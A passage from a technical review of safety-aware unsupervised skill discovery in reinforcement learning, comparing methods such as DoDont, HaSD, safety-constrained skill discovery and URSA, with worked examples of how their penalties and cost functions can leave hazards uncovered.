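| Without the policy loss | 0.463 ± 0.069 | 0.230 ± 0.054 |
| Without the ratio loss | 0.508 ± 0.077 | 0.235 ± 0.035 |
| ACF's scores with MSA's losses | 0.486 ± 0.049 | 0.264 ± 0.034 |

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that every loss is important. The table clearly supports this for the forward loss. But removing the ratio loss, which contains the method's main idea, lowers the first score by only 0.057, less than the standard deviation of the runs without it, and slightly improves the second score. In DoorKey, at least, most of the separation seems to come from something other than the ratio loss.

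A score of 0.565 is also far too low for a usable list of state variables. It is low partly because the average includes the door's vertical position, which the agent can't change and which ACF failed to recover. But components that respond to the wrong variables would cause trouble for focused skills. If the component for a vase also shifts by a fifth of its range when the robot crosses the room, each crossing adds a penalty of 0.2λ for an untouched vase, and the agent could reduce the penalty by staying near its starting point.

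### DUSDi on images

Hu and colleagues have gone furthest in training skills on learned variables. They replaced the state in Multi-Particle with 64-by-64-pixel images and trained an object-centric encoder, which describes a scene object by object. DUSDi then learned skills from the encoder's output. On two downstream tasks, with three training runs each, it performed about as well as it had with the true state. The comparison methods had failed to learn these tasks even with the true state.

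This suggests that imperfect variables can be good enough for skills that control their targets. The test is weaker evidence about side effects, because it measured task returns and DUSDi's penalty for influencing other variables is mild. A skill can earn a good return with variables that are slightly mixed up, but a penalty that compares the start with the end responds to every error in the variables that should have stayed the same. Multi-Particle is also an easy scene, with coloured circles for the agents and stations. Hu and colleagues list the need for a factored state as a limitation of their method and expect better encoders to reduce it.

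### What separate control leaves out

Recovering the variables that an agent controls is a sensible starting point for avoiding side effects, because the agent can't damage something it can't affect. For the same reason, ACF's failure to recover the door's position does no harm here. The difficult variables are those that the agent affects only together with other things or only over several steps.

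One of them is the plant in the three-by-three grid, because any step that kills it also moves the agent. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the plant its own component, though ACF may still find one, as its results with the taxi and the passenger suggest. If the plant is instead mixed into the components for position, a skill that targets position can trample it without a penalty.

Slow effects are also hard to detect, because the change in each step is small relative to the noise. Suppose a heater warms a room by 0.01 degrees per step, while the temperature drifts randomly by about 0.1 degrees per step. The average log ratio between heating and doing nothing is 0.01² / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.005 nats, compared with about 3.7 for the lamp's power switch. After 1,000 steps, the room is ten degrees warmer than it would have been, but a method that compares single steps has very little signal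 to learn from.

ACF can entirely miss effects that a robot has through others. If a robot opens a gate and a dog later runs out into the road, the robot's action changed only the gate at the time. By the time the dog runs, it would do so whether or not the robot acted at that moment, so ACF attributes its movement to the natural course of events. *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges the same limitation in its own features, which can't account for the influence of other agents or for things that change by themselves.

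Looking more than one step ahead helps only partly. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) tested an encoder that extends action-based learning over longer periods. In a maze, the encoder's output responded to changes in almost exactly the places the agent could reach, and distant changes had little effect on it. Such an encoder would cover most things a robot might bump into, but it could miss effects on the houses at the other end of a power line.

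Even objects within reach may be hard to learn about if the agent rarely touches them. Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, study robots that can influence an object only through contact. In air hockey, the puck keeps sliding until the paddle hits it, so most recorded transitions contain no information about how the robot can affect the puck. They therefore train more often on moments when the robot and the object are close to the distance at which they touch. This improved results by about 19.8% on average in simulation and raised the success rate of a real air hockey robot from 25% to 60%. ACF also learns by comparing transitions and would probably benefit from the same kind of sampling. However, the method calculates distance from the positions of the robot and the object, so it already needs the variables that ACF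 is supposed to find.

An object-centric encoder has an advantage because it can give a vase its own entry in the state representation before the robot touches it. It may still miss properties that aren't visible, such as a freezer's temperature.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have trained focused skills on learned variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues left other ways of representing the state to future work, and Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested how well ACF recovers variables but did not train skills on them. ForageWorld rendered as images would be a natural first test. Learned components have no names, so experimenters would have to work out which component stands for which object before choosing targets.

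Skills could also help to find the variables. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that an agent with better control over its environment could refine its list of variables. ACF compares single actions with doing nothing, but it could in principle compare whole skills with doing nothing for the same length of time. A skill that tramples the plant and returns to its starting cell changes only the plant, so the plant would become separately controllable. Slow effects would also have time to build up. But the agent needs good variables to learn such skills in the first place, so it would probably have to alternate between improving the variables and improving the skills. It would also have to cause side effects, such as trampling plants, to discover the variables they change.

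## Guiding skill discovery with human judgements and safety constraints

Even with a complete list of variables, an agent doesn't know which changes do harm. A focused skill for fetching the resource is penalised for trampling the plant in the grid, but also for watering it when it needs water. Several methods let people supply this judgement while the agent is learning its skills, by showing videos, comparing or labelling short stretches of behaviour, or writing a formula for unsafe states.

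### Videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour

*Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee et al., 2024) introduced DoDont, which learns from videos of wanted ("do") and unwanted ("don't") behaviour. The videos don't need to include actions or rewards. The standard set-up uses eight videos, four of each kind, although the number given in the abstract is less than eight.

A network first learns to tell the two sets apart. It receives two consecutive frames and outputs p̂(s, s′), the estimated probability that they come from a do video. The agent then learns skills with METRA's distance-maximising objective, except that the network's output replaces METRA's limit of 1 on how far φ can change per step:

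maximise E[Σ (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z], subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ p̂(s, s′)

In practice, Kim and colleagues keep METRA's limit of 1 and multiply the reward instead:

r = p̂(s, s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

They derive the second form from the first and prefer it because the instructions take effect before the agent has learned a good φ. But the derivation divides φ(s) by a number that also depends on the next state, so the two forms are not strictly equivalent. Suppose a robot can get from one state to another in ten steps, either by running (p̂ = 0.95) or by rolling (p̂ = 0.05). Under the first form, the rolling route limits the difference in φ between the two states to 0.5, so running there also earns at most 0.5. The second form distinguishes the two routes because it multiplies the reward by p̂, so running earns up to 9.5 and rolling up to 0.5.

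An unwanted step earns almost no reward, but it doesn't reduce the reward the agent has already earned. As with focused LSD, the agent can therefore still increase its total reward by breaking a vase if doing so lets it walk farther.

The main tests used two simulated robots, the two-legged Cheetah and the four-legged Quadruped, with four seeds each. Kim and colleagues also tried METRA with a hand-written reward in place of the network.

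| Do videos | Don't videos | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Random movements | METRA's Quadruped mostly rolled, while DoDont's ran upright, even in directions that the videos didn't show |
| Moving right, where it is safe | Moving left, into a hazardous area | DoDont covered the safe side and avoided the other, while METRA covered both. The hand-written reward also worked very well |
| Running | Rolling or flipping | DoDont learned to run without rolling or flipping. The hand-written reward failed on the Cheetah |

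A designer can easily write a reward of 1 for the right side and 0 for the left, but flipping is harder to describe because a running Cheetah's body sometimes moves enough to trigger the penalty for flips. Videos therefore seem most useful for behaviour that people recognise easily but struggle to define.

The Quadruped learned to run from just one video of each kind. It took much longer to learn when Kim and colleagues raised every network output below 0.5 to 0.5, so that unwanted behaviour still earned half the reward.

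The videos have to come from the agent's own environment, a limitation Kim and colleagues acknowledge. For the two running robots, they made the do videos with other agents trained on the task reward for more than two million steps, so they had already solved the task of running. The network also has no sound basis for judging things that appear in neither set of videos. If no video contains a vase, its output when the robot breaks one may depend mostly on whether the robot is running.

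### Choosing between two clips

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, collect judgements during training instead. The method, HaSD, shows a person two short segments of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better. People can therefore respond to behaviour that nobody foresaw. A network learns to score each step, and it predicts the person's choice from the total scores R₁ and R₂ of the two segments:

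P(first segment preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, the predicted probability is 0.73. The agent adds the learned score r̂ to LSD's reward:

r = α r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Hussonnois and colleagues start the weight α at 0, because the agent's early behaviour is too aimless for comparisons to be informative, and then set it to 0.2 in their experiments. A higher α gives skills that fit the preferences better but vary less. They warn that α must never be negative, because the agent can then discover skills contrary to human values. With a negative α, a network that has learned more accurately what people dislike would direct the agent towards it more precisely.

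They also trained a version whose policy takes α, between 0 and 1, as an input, so that a user can choose the balance after training. At α = 0, its skills ignore hazards much as LSD's do, so anyone who controls α can turn off hazard avoidance.

The most informative test resembles the ForageWorld test with an incomplete reward. Each agent learned skills in a round room with four hazardous areas. A high-level policy then learned to reach random goals, with a reward for reaching the goal and no information about the hazards. The table gives averages over nine seeds, with 1,000 goals. SMERL is an earlier method that first maximises a reward and then looks for different ways to earn it.

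| Skills | Goals reached | Average cost from hazards |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL with learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL with the true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD's skills reduced the cost by 44% compared with LSD's and reached almost as many goals. The high-level policy chose a new skill at every step, which gave it much more freedom than a policy that must let each skill finish. The agent still showed some restraint despite this freedom, but it did enter hazardous areas.

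Hussonnois and colleagues then used Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots and hazards. In Hazard-Room, the preferred behaviour was to travel far while avoiding four hazardous areas and staying within the walls. With two of the five robots, HaSD balanced coverage and safety better than LSD. With the other three, LSD hardly learned to move around, so it rarely ran into hazards and the comparison is weak evidence about safety. In Push-Room, the preferred behaviour was to move a box as far as possible, and HaSD moved it over more of the room than LSD did with every robot. A focused skill that had to protect the box would instead learn to leave it in place. Preferences can encourage a change as well as forbid it, whereas a count of side effects can only discourage changes.

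Nearly all of these preferences came from a formula rather than a person. In Hazard-Room, the formula was the distance from the start, minus 100 for being in a hazardous area and 10 for passing through a wall. In the round room, cutting the number of answers to 40 reduced alignment to about LSD's level. For one test with human answers, the researchers made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour. They trained a model on these answers and used it as the simulated person, and the results were similar but noisier.

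A comparison also doesn't show whether either segment is acceptable. If the robot breaks one vase in the first segment and two in the second, the person can only choose the first.

### Naming the behaviour

Preferences are hard to use when a robot should learn several kinds of behaviour, because it may not make sense to ask whether a good run is better than a good jump. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana instead ask the person to name what a segment shows, such as running or jumping, or to mark it as irrelevant.

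They calculate how often each kind of question is informative when half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over the relevant categories. A request for a label is informative 50% of the time, however many categories there are. For preferences, they assume that the person has one category in mind and that the question is informative only if the first segment belongs to it and the second doesn't. This happens 10.9% of the time with four relevant categories and 3.0% with sixteen.

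This calculation somewhat undervalues preferences. It assigns no information to a choice between a steady run and a stumbling run, although the agent can learn from that choice which run is better. Both would be labelled "running", and the difference between them may matter more for safety than the category they share.

Each skill has one relevant category assigned to it, and the agent divides its skills equally among the categories so that it can't settle for the easiest. The reward has three parts:

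r = exploration + diversity + w × log P(assigned category | state, action)

A network trained on the labels estimates the probability, and w rises from 0 to 1 as the labels come in.

Hussonnois and colleagues pre-trained four simulated walking or running robots with 1,400 simulated labels and five seeds per method. After further training on specific tasks, the labelling method's skills were more likely than not to beat those of every other method. Before that training, their advantage over HaSD was not statistically clear. In a two-dimensional room where the categories were sectors to visit, the labelling method covered the sectors more evenly than HaSD, which covered them much less well once there were four or more.

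The researchers also provided 400 real labels in about 20 minutes and obtained similar skills in the room with four sectors. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside a target sector. That leniency is harmless here, but people who overlook slight contact with a hazard would teach the agent to clip hazards.

None of these experiments measured safety. The irrelevant category combines dangerous behaviour with merely useless behaviour. The Cheetah's relevant skills included backflips, which DoDont had used videos to train the same robot to avoid. A backflip can damage a real robot, but whether it is unwanted also depends on the robot's purpose.

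### A limit on the probability of failure

A designer who can define the dangers doesn't need people to judge every kind of behaviour. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, require a function I(s) that is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises the mutual information between skills and state transitions, subject to

E[I(s)] < ε

where ε is the highest failure probability that the designer will tolerate. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the current behaviour will lead to an unsafe state:

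Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

If a robot is certain to push a box out of reach in three steps, then with γ = 0.9 the estimate is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The agent can therefore correct its movement before the damage happens. The policy maximises

Q_skill(s, a) − λ (Q_safe(s, a) − ε)

Here the agent adjusts λ itself, raising it while the estimated risk is above ε and lowering it when the risk is below. Unlike the fixed λ of focused skills, an adjustable λ can increase as LSD's distance reward grows. An acceptable failure rate is also easier to choose than a penalty.

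The test used a simulated robot with two arms, a table and a box, running in 16,000 parallel copies. The designers listed five unsafe conditions:

- A joint is beyond 95% of its range.
- A joint turns faster than 10 radians per second.
- A contact force on the robot reaches 100 newtons.
- A hand moves faster than 2 metres per second.
- The box is outside the area the robot can reach.

Most of these conditions protect the robot, as does the style factor that Cathomen and colleagues gave their walking robot. Only the last condition directly concerns the box.

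The agent practised random sequences of three skills, each lasting 100 steps, so it also learned to start a skill safely from wherever the previous one had ended. Focused VIC lacks this practice. The safety rate, the share of episodes without a violation, hardly changed when the researchers varied the length of each skill. It fell gradually in episodes longer than those in training but stayed above 90%.

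A high-level policy then learned to turn the box, move it, or do both, with a reward that covered only the box's final position and orientation. When the policy used skills trained without the constraint, almost every episode included a violation. With the constrained skills, it was safer and learned the tasks faster. Kim, Kwon and colleagues suspect that the constraint helped by leaving fewer behaviours to search through.

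The project page's claim that the skills "inherently" satisfy the constraints is too strong, and so is the title of an earlier version of the work, *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*. If each episode independently has a 90% chance of being safe, the chance of ten safe episodes in a row is only about 35%. The safety critic also has to be trained on failures before it can predict them. Those failures are harmless in simulation, but a real robot could break itself while learning.

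### A cost critic on a real robot

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) presents URSA, a method that trained skills on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. URSA needs less real experience because it learns a model of the robot's environment and practises mostly inside that model.

URSA defines a skill z by the average of certain features over time. If the features record which feet touch the ground, (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) describes a limp in which the left feet are down 80% of the time and the right feet 30%. An encoder can also learn the features. For each skill, the robot solves this problem:

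maximise V(s, z), subject to ‖average features − z‖ ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0

URSA needs a task reward as well as a safety rule. Here the reward is for walking forwards, and V is the expected return from it. For safety, the designer writes a cost that is positive in unsafe states. The cost critic, C, predicts the discounted sum of future costs, and URSA trains every skill to keep C at or below zero. When the critic predicts danger, the training objective gives less weight to walking and to matching z, and more to reducing the cost. URSA also never adds features from unsafe states to the collection from which it draws new skills.

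In the main experiment, a state was safe if a score for upright posture was above 0.7, and the cost was

c = 0.7 − upright score

This formula lets upright steps offset falls. Suppose the score runs from 0 for a robot on its back to 1 for a fully upright one. The formula then gives −0.3 for each upright step and 0.7 for each step on its back. Ignoring the discount, a robot could spend 30% of its time on its back and still satisfy the constraint, since 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The walking reward gives little incentive to do so, because it rewards speed only while the robot is upright. In a second experiment, Grillotti and colleagues used max(0.7 − score, 0) for several posture scores, so safe steps could no longer offset unsafe ones.

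The real robot learned a range of gaits from five hours of data. The researchers then disabled joints or whole legs and let it search for a skill that still worked. URSA outperformed the comparison methods in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones, though each real result comes from only two runs. The tests measured variety, walking performance and the accuracy of speed control. They didn't count falls with and without the constraint, so we don't know how much the critic protected the robot.

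Grillotti and colleagues would like future versions to learn the safety boundary from data. Choosing the encoder inputs also takes expertise, because leaving out the rear legs would probably make their movements less varied. A person still had to carry the robot back whenever it left the training area.

### What labels, costs and variable lists leave open

Each kind of input leaves a different part of the judgement unspecified. Picture a household robot with two arms.

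| Input | What it leaves open | A hazard it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Videos, preferences or labels | Anything people can't see in the clip, and behaviour unlike the examples | The robot brushes a stove knob and lets out a little gas, but the clip looks like careful work |
| A cost function | Every danger that its author didn't list | The robot gently tips a glass of water over a laptop, within the five limits for the two-armed robot |
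| A list of variables with a focused penalty | Which changes are harmful, and what happens between the start and end of a skill | The robot swings a knife past somebody's face and puts it back in the drawer |

The methods also treat unforeseen changes differently. A cost function permits whatever it doesn't cover. The focused penalty discourages even useful changes to non-target variables, which is safer but more restrictive. With human labels, the outcome depends on how the network generalises, which is hard to predict before the agent tries something new.

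Because the methods miss different hazards, combining them could cover more. A list that includes the knob's angle and the laptop's state would expose the first two hazards, and a person watching the robot would object to the knife. People could also judge the variables, as in the querying method of Zhang and colleagues. For example, they could rate how bad it would be for each variable to change and in which direction, and the ratings could weight the penalty. A kitchen with 185 non-target variables would take 185 ratings, far fewer than the 1,400 comparisons for HaSD, and each rating would have a clear meaning. But Colaço Carr and colleagues would have to relax their definition, which makes no exception for welcome changes such as watering a dry plant.
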